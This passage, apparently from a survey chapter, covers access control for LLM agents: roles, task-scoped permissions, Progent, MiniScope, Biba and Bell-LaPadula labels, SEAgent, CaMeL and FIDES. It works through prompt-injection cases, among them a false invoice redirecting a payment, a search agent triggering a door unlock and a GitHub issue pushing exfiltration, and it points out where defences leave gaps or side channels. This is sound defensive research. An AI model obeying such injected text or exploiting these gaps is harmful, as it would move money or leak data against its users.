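Sandhu and colleagues mostly had people in mind, but they noted that a "user" could also be an autonomous agent. Role-based access control suits agent teams because their developers already write job descriptions. In CrewAI, a toolkit for building agent teams, a manager agent plans the work and hands it to specialists such as a researcher or a writer. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes attaching a fixed set of permissions to each of these jobs. An agent with the role `DataReader` could then never write data or send messages, even if a faulty plan included those steps. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) likewise warns against running agents without a managed identity and least-privilege roles.

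A job title in a prompt doesn't restrict an agent by itself, so the runtime has to enforce the role. Sandhu and colleagues let the user choose which roles are active, so that a powerful role can stay switched off until it is needed. For an agent, the runtime should make this choice, because if the agent's model made it, an injected instruction could cause it to switch on its most powerful role.

Role hierarchies need similar care because a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it, as a physician inherits the permissions of a general health-care provider. If a developer arranged the invoice team like an organisation chart, with the coordinator above the other three agents, the coordinator would inherit their four permissions, none of which it needs. Sandhu and colleagues describe "private roles", whose permissions do not pass upwards, but leaving out the hierarchy is simpler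 in this case.

### Combining the agent's rights with the user's

An agent's role does not settle what it may do for a particular person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the company running an agent and the person using it limit it independently. A user may request something that company policy prohibits, and the company may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. The agent's rights should therefore be the intersection of both sets:

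*allowed* = *P*(agent's role) ∩ *P*(user).

If an intern asks the invoice system to make a payment, the runtime blocks the call because the intern's rights don't include `pay`, even though the payer agent's role does. If the finance manager makes a request and text in an email leads the reader agent to call `pay`, the runtime blocks that call too, because the reader agent's role doesn't include `pay`, even though the manager may make payments. The same rule stops the employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries.

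To apply the rule, the runtime must track which user's request started the work. If the request identifies only the coordinator, the payer may use the coordinator's rights, or none. The rule also needs exceptions for an agent's own housekeeping. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its customers could not access, and a strict intersection would have blocked this. An administrator can grant permission for such operations separately, as long as the user cannot choose their target.

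### Separation of duty

Some permissions are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Separation of duty prevents one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive process. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, one employee initiates a payment and another authorises it, so fraud requires two people.

A static rule prohibits anyone from having both roles. A dynamic rule lets the same person have both but prevents them from authorising a payment they initiated. The dynamic rule is more flexible, but the system has to check who initiated each payment as well as which roles each person has.

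In the invoice system, a static rule could bar any agent from being both reader and payer, but the payer would still receive the false account number in the reader's report.

Having a second agent approve payments would be a weaker safeguard than having a second employee do it. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duty fails when one person has two user IDs. Two agents have separate IDs, but they may run on the same model and read the same report, so one piece of text could mislead both. Checking the payment against the company's own records, or having a person look up the account, is a more independent check.

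Roles also don't control sequences of operations, which Sandhu and colleagues leave out of their model. Giving the reader and the messenger separate roles therefore doesn't prevent them from colluding.

### What the payer's role still allows

Giving each of the four agents its own role reduces the number of allowed agent-tool pairs from sixteen to four, as in the narrow access matrix. But the payer's role still allows payments to any account, so the attack with the false account number works as before.

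If the company created a narrower role for each combination of supplier and spending limit, it would have to maintain 1,000 payer roles for 200 suppliers and five limits.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's idea of a transaction offers a better solution. The developer could replace `pay` with a tool that accepts a supplier's number and looks up the account itself, so the model could not enter the attacker's account. The tool could still pay the wrong supplier or pay too much, because the limits, supplier 17 and 500 euros, come from this request and not from the payer's job.

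Attribute-based access control can express such limits because its rules refer to properties of the subject, the object, the action and the circumstances. One rule could cover every supplier by letting the payer make a payment if the account matches the record of the supplier named in the task and the amount is within the task's limit. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate makes this kind of check on each call, but a person or program has to supply the values for each new task.

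### From roles to tasks

Companies assign employees permissions by role because setting them for each task would take too much work. An administrator would have to change a person's permissions several times a day, often without knowing what the person was about to do. A role is a compromise that covers everything the job might require. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns it.

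Noyan tested this on 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. The tasks came from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, and each was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Each department had a role that set a fixed ceiling on permissions. A small language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicted the required permissions from each task description. The agent received only the predicted permissions that the role allowed.

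To measure exposure, Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by risk, and the weights add up to 31. The table shows the results on the 100 tasks the model had not seen.

| Limit on the agent | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Prediction from the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The baseline is an agent with all 15 permissions. Assigning permissions by role removed little of this exposure because each department does many kinds of work. Predicting the permissions needed for each task removed three times as much, but wrongly removing a permission also raises the score, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%. Almost a quarter of tasks lost a permission they needed and would have failed or required human help.

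Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct, averaged over the 15 types) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left fewer tasks without a needed permission but granted unnecessary permissions more often.

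Much of the error may come from the permissions themselves. `database_read` alone accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so a better model could not make it safe. When Noyan simulated replacing the model's prediction for external email with a fixed list of allowed recipients, precision rose and the share of tasks that lost a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

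Noyan also tried a form of separation of duty, using three rules that prohibited combinations of permissions such as reading a database and sending external email, except in departments whose work requires both. The rules had no effect when the prediction was working, because it never granted a prohibited combination. Without the prediction, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. A dynamic rule, which blocks an agent only when it tries to use the second permission, should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan did not test one.

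The results show that task descriptions contain much more information about the necessary permissions than roles do. However, all the tasks were synthetic. The same six departments appeared in the training and test sets, so the model might do worse in a new company. None of the tasks contained an attack, so it is unknown how the system would perform against an attacker who can influence the description. Noyan expects it to grant too many permissions in that case.

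### Describing narrow permissions

Noyan's 15 permissions could not limit a payment to supplier 17. *AC4A* describes permissions more precisely. Each permission combines an action with a resource in a hierarchy that the application defines. In a calendar, `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` with the action `read` lets an agent see one day. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January.

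When the agent makes a call, the application specifies which permissions the call needs. From these, AC4A subtracts everything covered by the permissions the user has granted, and it allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if an agent needs to read 14 to 16 October but has permission for only the 14th and 15th, AC4A denies the call because the 16th isn't covered.

Granting permission for each action separately also prevents some harmful shortcuts. An agent might delete an existing appointment to make room for a meeting. If the user has granted `create` but not `write`, the agent can add the meeting but cannot delete anything.

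The same scheme works for agents that use web pages, where AC4A controls access to parts of a page. The user still has to decide what to grant, and the application has to match every call to the right resource. AC4A's evaluation has two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. They show that the scheme can work but don't measure how well it stops attacks or how much effort it requires from users.

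### Computing the smallest set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reduces that effort by calculating the permissions. It starts from OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already use when one program asks for access to another. One scope may let a program read mail, while a broader one also lets it send and delete mail.

In MiniScope, the agent first submits a plan listing the tools it intends to call. MiniScope then solves an optimisation problem to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve any scopes they have not already granted. It then checks each call and keeps the user's login details away from the agent.

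Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. Commercial models chose the best set of scopes in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

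MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's task needs. If an injected instruction adds a payment to the plan, the set will include the scopes for it, and only the user can notice that the payment doesn't belong there. The difficulty is knowing what the task requires, as it is in the definition of privilege escalation, where the minimal set of actions is unknown.

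A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. Suppose an agent could find a supplier's account number either in the supplier records or in old correspondence. Neither permission contains the other, so the choice depends on which data the company considers more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost model, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the model's answer is unique.

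MiniScope also offers no protection within a scope. If the user has approved a scope for sending email, the agent can send email to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues accept this in exchange for asking the user fewer questions.

### Rules that change with the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write rules that also cover the arguments of each call. In the invoice example, their system would work like this:

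1. A policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes rules that allow `read_inbox`, `read_suppliers` for supplier 17, and `pay` for amounts up to 500 euros.
2. Ordinary software compares each call with the rules. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When `read_suppliers` returns the account number, the policy model proposes a new rule that limits `pay` to that account.
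4. A solver, which is a program that can prove or disprove logical statements, checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow, even if an attacker controls what the policy model writes. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

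With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. In a team of one coordinator and six specialists, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That test used a single policy for the whole team, so it did not test separate policies for each agent.

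These main results provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, because the researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, as a worst case representing a careless user. The solver therefore didn't prevent any expansion, and the low success rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would not require many decisions.

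Monotonic confinement also has a gap in the invoice example, because an attacker can influence which permissions remain even when none have grown. The initial rules allow a payment of up to 500 euros to any account. Suppose the agent reads the email before it looks up the supplier, and the policy model takes the account number from the email. The model would then propose a rule that allows payments only to the attacker. Because this rule is narrower than the old one, it would take effect without approval and block the genuine payment.

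### Who should write the policy

Progent, MiniScope and AC4A all use ordinary software to check each call, but they get their rules from different sources. Researchers disagree about how much a language model should be involved in writing the rules.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, want a model to play a large part in access control. They argue that fixed rules cannot take account of relationships, intentions and social norms, and they propose a separate reasoning engine that would. In their example, a senior manager, Alice, and a junior analyst, Bob, both ask for a summary of the quarterly financial report. The engine gives Alice the full figures. It also answers Bob, but with an overview that leaves out client names and sensitive numbers.

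This is a position paper with no experiments, and its example doesn't quite show why a model is needed. Alice and Bob have different roles, so a fixed rule could decide who sees the client names. A model would be more useful for judging whether a particular sentence in Bob's summary reveals a confidential strategy, which is hard to specify in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues recognise that the agent's own model should not make these decisions, because an attacker can manipulate it. They would separate the engine from the agent and combine it with formal logic. But the engine would still read the context of each request, which may include the attacker's text.

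Critics consider it a fatal weakness that the same email can influence both an action and the rule meant to restrict it, because the rule then offers little protection. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated the instructions given to models in charge of access control and defeated all four agents tested. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead has users define the rules, so that enforcement does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

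*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing rules by hand is error-prone. People also could not write a separate policy for every request an assistant might receive. The paper adds that Progent might relax its rules when it updates them after a tool returns malicious text, though Progent's current version requires approval for such changes.

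### Drafting from trusted input only

One compromise is to let a model write the rules before it sees anything an attacker could have written. In *Sapien* (2026), the policy model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Data that arrives later can affect whether a call passes a rule, but it cannot change the rule. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any of the code, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

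Progent provides the best test of this approach, because Shi and colleagues also ran it with the updates switched off, so that the rules came only from the user's request and the list of tools. Attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 39.9% without any defence. Most of the protection therefore came from rules that no attacker could influence. Isolating the policy model still has drawbacks, because allowing updates reduced the rate further, to 1.0%, and helped agents complete more tasks.

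That drawback is greatest when the request refers to untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, the policy model cannot predict which tools the list will require. It must either grant too many permissions at the start or request more later. A person can approve the later requests, but has to distinguish Alice's instructions from an attacker's, which is the problem the rules were meant to solve.

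The model can also make mistakes without an attacker, as the commercial models did in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) adds that a model may turn the same written policy into different rules each time it runs, so checking the rules for one invoice does not guarantee that the next will get the same ones. A company could approve one template for all supplier payments and let the model fill in only the supplier and the limit. This would be more predictable, but somebody would have to define the common kinds of work in advance, as they do with roles.

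In a team of agents, untrusted input is also easy to mistake for trusted input. The payer receives its task from the coordinator, which by then has read the reader's report. If the runtime based the payer's permissions on the coordinator's message, the attacker's account number could end up in the rules. The runtime should instead set the whole team's limits from the user's original request, before the reader opens the mailbox.

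The request "pay supplier 17's invoice, at most 500 euros" contains enough information for a model to write a rule requiring the account to match the company's record for supplier 17 and the amount not to exceed 500 euros. The runtime looks up the record when the payer calls `pay`, and refuses the attacker's account. The attacker could still inflate the amount to 500 euros, because the rule uses nothing from the invoice. If the user had asked the system to "pay whatever came in this week", the request would name neither a supplier nor a limit. The rule could restrict payments to suppliers in the company's records, but a person would have to confirm which invoices were genuine.

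## Mandatory access control: labels and rules that agents cannot change

Progent, MiniScope and similar systems set new rules for each task, whereas mandatory access control uses one set for the whole system. A central authority, such as a company's security team, writes the rules in advance, and they bind everyone. Even a file's owner can share it only with subjects that the rules already allow to read it.

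The rules compare labels, which the authority attaches to every subject and object. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains why programs, and not only people, need labels. A program that reads one object and writes to another may copy information between them. The system cannot determine whether a given program does this, so it has to treat every program as if it does. Someone with top-secret clearance can therefore log in at the lower secret level, and the programs he then runs have only secret clearance, however much the organisation trusts him. The same caution suits agents, because an agent's model may follow a stranger's instructions even when its user is trustworthy.

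### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

The best-known secrecy rules belong to a model that began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). If *L*(*s*) is the clearance of subject *s* and *L*(*o*) is the classification of object *o*, the rules are:

- No read up: *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≤ *L*(*s*).
- No write down: *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≥ *L*(*s*).

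As *Bell LaPadula* (2019) explains, the subject also needs discretionary permission, so labels can only narrow what owners allow.

The rule against writing down stops the Trojan horse that Drake gave to Doe. Suppose Doe's sensitive file is secret and Drake has only public clearance. Drake can read only public files, so his utility has to copy the secrets into a public file. If Doe runs the utility with secret clearance, it can read the sensitive file but cannot write to a public one. If he runs it with public clearance, it cannot read the sensitive file. Doe cannot waive either rule, so the attack fails even though he trusts Drake.

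Secrecy rules don't stop the false invoice, because that attacker wants to get information into the system, not out of it. Ken Biba proposed rules for this problem in 1977. Each subject and object has an integrity level *i*, which is higher the more trustworthy it is. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, gives the rules of Biba's most influential policy, strict integrity:

- No read down: *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*).
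- No write up: *s* may write to *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

The integrity rules are the secrecy rules with the order reversed. Integrity needs its own labels because many agents may need to read the account numbers in a company's supplier records, but very few should be able to change them.

Biba also allowed a subject to call only subjects whose integrity is no higher than its own. With suitable labels, this rule would stop an untrusted search agent from asking a trusted smart-lock agent to open the door.

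### After an agent opens a web page

Strict integrity would prevent a trusted agent from reading email from strangers or most of the web, which would make many agents useless. Biba's low-water-mark policy allows the reading but lowers the reader's integrity. When *s* reads *o*, its new level is

*i*′(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

The rule against writing up then applies at the new level.

Suppose an agent starts out trusted, and `pay` accepts calls only from trusted agents. The agent opens a web page that anyone could have written, so it becomes untrusted. From then on, the runtime refuses every payment the agent requests, without needing to detect whether the page contained an injection or whether the model obeyed it. If the agent had requested the payment before opening the page, the runtime would have allowed it.

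Biba's ring policy is the most permissive of the three. It lets a subject read anything without lowering its integrity level and relies on the program to check what it reads.

| Biba's policy | Can a trusted agent open an untrusted page? | Can it make a payment afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | Not applicable |
| Low-water mark | Yes | No |
| Ring | Yes | Yes |

An agent with a fixed set of tools is much like a program under the ring policy. Its model has to decide which text to rely on, and models do this unreliably.

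The drawback of the low-water mark is that integrity can only fall. The lecture slides *Integrity Policies* (2008) describe the result as "Everything gets contaminated". A program could recover only by restarting. An agent can do the same by clearing its context, but it then loses what it has learned. If it keeps a summary of the web page, the summary is as untrusted as the page.

### SEAgent: labels on agents and tools

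SEAgent, the defence in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, applies mandatory access control to teams of agents. Its privacy labels follow the Bell-LaPadula model, and its integrity labels follow the Biba model. It also labels tools by what they do.

| Label | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
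| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Tools, databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tools, databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the agent or the data. A tool's privacy and integrity labels describe the data it returns.

While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves. Users, agents, tools and databases are the nodes. SEAgent adds an arrow whenever an agent calls a tool, receives a result or sends a message to another agent. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the graph with a list of policies. The policy against untrusted agents has three parts:

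- Goal: `deny`.
- Path: `agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B`. This matches any route from an agent A to a tool B, and the asterisk stands for whatever lies between them.
- Rule: A's integrity is unfiltered, and B's sensitivity is not low.

In the smart-lock attack, the search agent is unfiltered because it came from a third party, and `UnlockDoor` has high sensitivity. When the smart-lock agent tries to open the door, the graph contains the route

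search agent → smart-lock agent → `UnlockDoor`.

The route matches the path and the rule holds, so SEAgent refuses the call and warns the user, even though the smart-lock agent is trusted and its model treated the request as genuine.

Another policy denies sensitive write and execute operations if unfiltered data from an external tool could have influenced them, and a similar one covers data from unfiltered databases. The last policy prevents an agent from sending email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. In the invoice system, this could stop the reader and the messenger from colluding to leak the mailbox, which giving them separate roles could not do. But it might also block the confirmation to supplier 17, because the graph would contain the same route from the mailbox to the outgoing email.

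### How well SEAgent worked

The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT. In IsolateGPT, a central model called the hub plans the task and assigns each step to a compartment with its own model. The table shows how often attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against each.

| Tasks | Undefended | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
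| Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Workspace | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

IsolateGPT did much worse when the attacker's text came from a poisoned database. If the text reached the hub, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. SEAgent again stopped all the attacks.

These zeros largely follow from the design. The attacks require an agent to make a sensitive call after receiving untrusted data, and the policies prohibit that sequence whatever the model does. The researchers also measured how often the policies block legitimate work, using API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 tools and 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. IsolateGPT's false positive rates ranged from 5.26% to 18.31%.

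SEAgent produced false positives on only two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted, as the researchers suggest, would prevent these errors, but it would also let anyone who can edit an article try to influence the same sensitive tools. API-Bank probably also understates how often such errors would occur, because an agent that handles email or invoices constantly has to act on outside data.

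SEAgent's labels are static. One label covers everything `read_inbox` returns, whether a message is from the company's director or a stranger. Somebody also has to assign the labels correctly. For the benchmarks, a language model generated them and people corrected the mistakes.

SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, whereas a fail-safe default would deny it. A policy can also require the user to decide, and the user can then permanently allow the same pattern. This is convenient, but mandatory access control is supposed to prevent users from granting such permissions.

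The evidence for teams of agents is weaker than for single agents. The smart-lock case is the only demonstration that SEAgent protects a team, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks. In tests of how well teams worked, nine agents on travel tasks reached 74% of their goals with SEAgent and 72% without it. Five agents on mortgage tasks reached 63% with it and 52% without it. But a language model simulated the tools in these tests, so the researchers didn't label the tools and left policy enforcement off. The results therefore don't show how much legitimate teamwork the policies would block.

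Static rules can still take the purpose of a task into account. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li et al., 2025) describes CSAgent, whose rules developers write and review before anyone uses the agent, an approach similar to that of SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux. Each rule applies to a particular function and user intent. For example, before deleting a file, CSAgent might check the path if the user wants to delete a particular file, but check for a backup if the user wants to clear up old files. At run time, a language model identifies the intent in the user's request, and ordinary software enforces the matching rules.

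CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks across three benchmarks but reduced utility by 9.33%. Gong and colleagues also tested having a model write the rules at run time instead. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, the rules it wrote for the same function varied between runs, with an average similarity of about 0.76, where 1 means identical.

### From labels on tools to labels on data

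SEAgent's labels are too coarse for the invoice system. The email is unfiltered external data and `pay` is highly sensitive, so SEAgent would refuse any payment once the reader's report reached the payer. This would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the payer from using the correct account number in the company's records. The graph shows that information from the mailbox reached the payer, but not whether the account number in the payment came from there.

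*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that checks calls between an agent and its tools. An administrator or developer labels each tool by the secrecy of what it reads and where it writes, and SAMOS tracks the secrecy level of the whole session.

The case study is an attack on an agent that uses GitHub, a code-hosting service. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues (bug reports and requests) in a public repository. An attacker has posted an issue with instructions to copy information from the user's private repositories into a public file. SAMOS marks the session as public when the agent reads the issue, then blocks the agent's attempt to read a private repository.

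The same GitHub tool can read both public and private repositories, so one label on the tool cannot distinguish them. Ntousakis suggests splitting the tool in two or having it return a label with each result.

Labelling each result leads to information flow control, in which software labels individual pieces of data and works out the label of anything derived from them. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is

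ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and combining public and secret data gives secret data. A label can also list who may read the data. In an example from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text derived from both.

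Before each tool call, the runtime compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri and colleagues consider two kinds of policy enough for most purposes. A trusted-action policy allows a call only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it, and can apply the same condition to particular arguments. A permitted-flow policy allows a call only if everyone who will receive the data is permitted to read it.

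A language model's output is difficult to label because anything in the model's context may influence it. The safe choice is to give the output the join of all the labels in the context. A single untrusted email then makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, as under Biba's low-water mark. Label creep occurs when labels become more restrictive until they block useful work.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how label tracking and policy enforcement affected task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks when nobody was attacking it, but an agent with these controls completed only 37.5%. On the Slack tasks, the rate fell from 93.3% to 20%.

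### CaMeL: fix the plan before reading anything

CaMeL reduces label creep by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the tool calls, as Prompt Flow Integrity does. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with its origin and with who may have access to it.
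3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the policy for that tool.

The tags in CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") are called capabilities, but they work like labels. Each tag describes a value, and a separate policy determines where that value may go, whereas an operating system's capability grants access by itself.

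The plan cannot change based on what the tools return, so an injected instruction cannot add a tool call. A fixed plan also rules out tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do, such as working through a to-do list in an email. CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose light checks for reading, a confirmation for changes within the user's environment, and full checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers.

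Information can also escape without passing through a tagged argument. Suppose a program contacts a website as many times as the value of a secret number. Each request looks harmless, but the website's owner can count the requests and learn the number. Error messages and timing can also leak information. The text that CaMeL shows its user can repeat an attacker's instruction, which the user may then follow.

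### FIDES: let the agent decide when to look

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues designed at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text but lets the planning model read it at a price. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

1. The planner starts with a trusted context and calls `read_inbox`. Adding the untrusted email would lower the integrity of that context, so software stores the text in a variable.
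2. A quarantined model extracts the amount into another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. If the planner has to read the email to decide what to do, it can inspect the variable. Its context is then untrusted for the rest of the task.
4. Before each call, software checks the label of the context and the label of each argument against the tool's policy.

FIDES also offers a compromise for step 3. If the planner only needs to know whether any email asks for a meeting, it can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on this answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker cannot fit an instruction into one bit. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, so this suits only decisions that would do little harm either way. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

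Its formal guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two situations with the same public data but different secrets. If the agent takes the same series of steps in both, everything it writes to public places must also be the same. In symbols, let *g* be the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, and let *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ mean that two sets of data agree on everything public. Then

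*d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂).

An attacker therefore cannot find the secret in the contents of a public message. But the secret may affect which actions the agent takes, and the guarantee does not cover what those actions reveal. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain amount, the email reveals something about the balance whatever it contains. To prevent this, the runtime would have to refuse almost every public action after the agent reads a secret. The guarantee also depends on correct labels and trustworthy tools.

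In the AgentDojo tests with policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Turning the checks on reduced both counts to zero. The checks provide the security, and hiding the text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks when the checks are on. These counts come from a manual review, which excluded attacks that altered the text of a message without changing the agent's plan or leaking secrets.

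The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES did better than the ordinary agent with the same checks in every category except travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted context. It still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. Some failures came from model errors, such as confusing variable names. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

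Many of the banking tasks failed by design. In these tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment. A better model cannot fix these failures, because the user has asked for exactly what the policy prohibits.

### Asking the user to vouch for data

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also designed FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information flow control. An ordinary agent in a sensitive setting has to ask a person before each consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks a policy. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without human approval.

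Prudentia, an improved planner, is given the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary conflicts with them. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. On a benchmark of simulated websites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

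Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent will treat that item as trusted too. The experiments counted interruptions on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each legitimate request, so they don't show how often people would notice the extra item.

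Microsoft has since added FIDES, as an experimental feature, to its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that a tool counts as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes that text. The toolkit hides such text from the main model by default, but a developer who turns this off will have to deal with label creep. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults and labels that weaken over time.

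### False values in a correct plan

Hiding untrusted text protects the agent's plan, but an attacker may only need to change a value that the plan uses. In the test of CaMeL, an attacker got access to the front door by adding a false ID to the message that contained the daughter's ID. The same could happen with FIDES, because an attacker can manipulate the quarantined model that extracts the ID.

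Costa and colleagues reply that a policy can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted plan. CaMeL can do this too, because its tags record that the ID came from a message. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses calls whose arguments contain untrusted data. The attack presumably worked because no such restriction applied to the ID.

That restriction would keep the attacker out, but it would also keep out the daughter, because her real ID arrived in the same message. A label records where a value came from but cannot show whether the value is true. The homeowner would have to confirm the ID or take it from a trusted source, such as a list of family members.

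The same choice arises in the invoice system. Suppose the policy for `pay` requires a trusted plan and a trusted account number, but allows the amount to come from the invoice if it is at most 500 euros.

| Source of the account number | Genuine invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The email | Refused | Refused |
| The company's record for supplier 17 | Pays supplier 17 | Pays supplier 17 |

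If the payer takes the number from the email, the rule that stops the theft also stops the honest payment.

Taking the account number from the supplier records avoids this, but only if the payer looks up the record using trusted input. In FIDES, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. The number 17 comes from the user's request, so the account number that `read_suppliers` returns for it is trusted. If the payer searched the records for the company name given in the email, the result would be untrusted, even though the records are reliable. It should be untrusted, because the attacker might be another supplier in the records who put its own name on the invoice.

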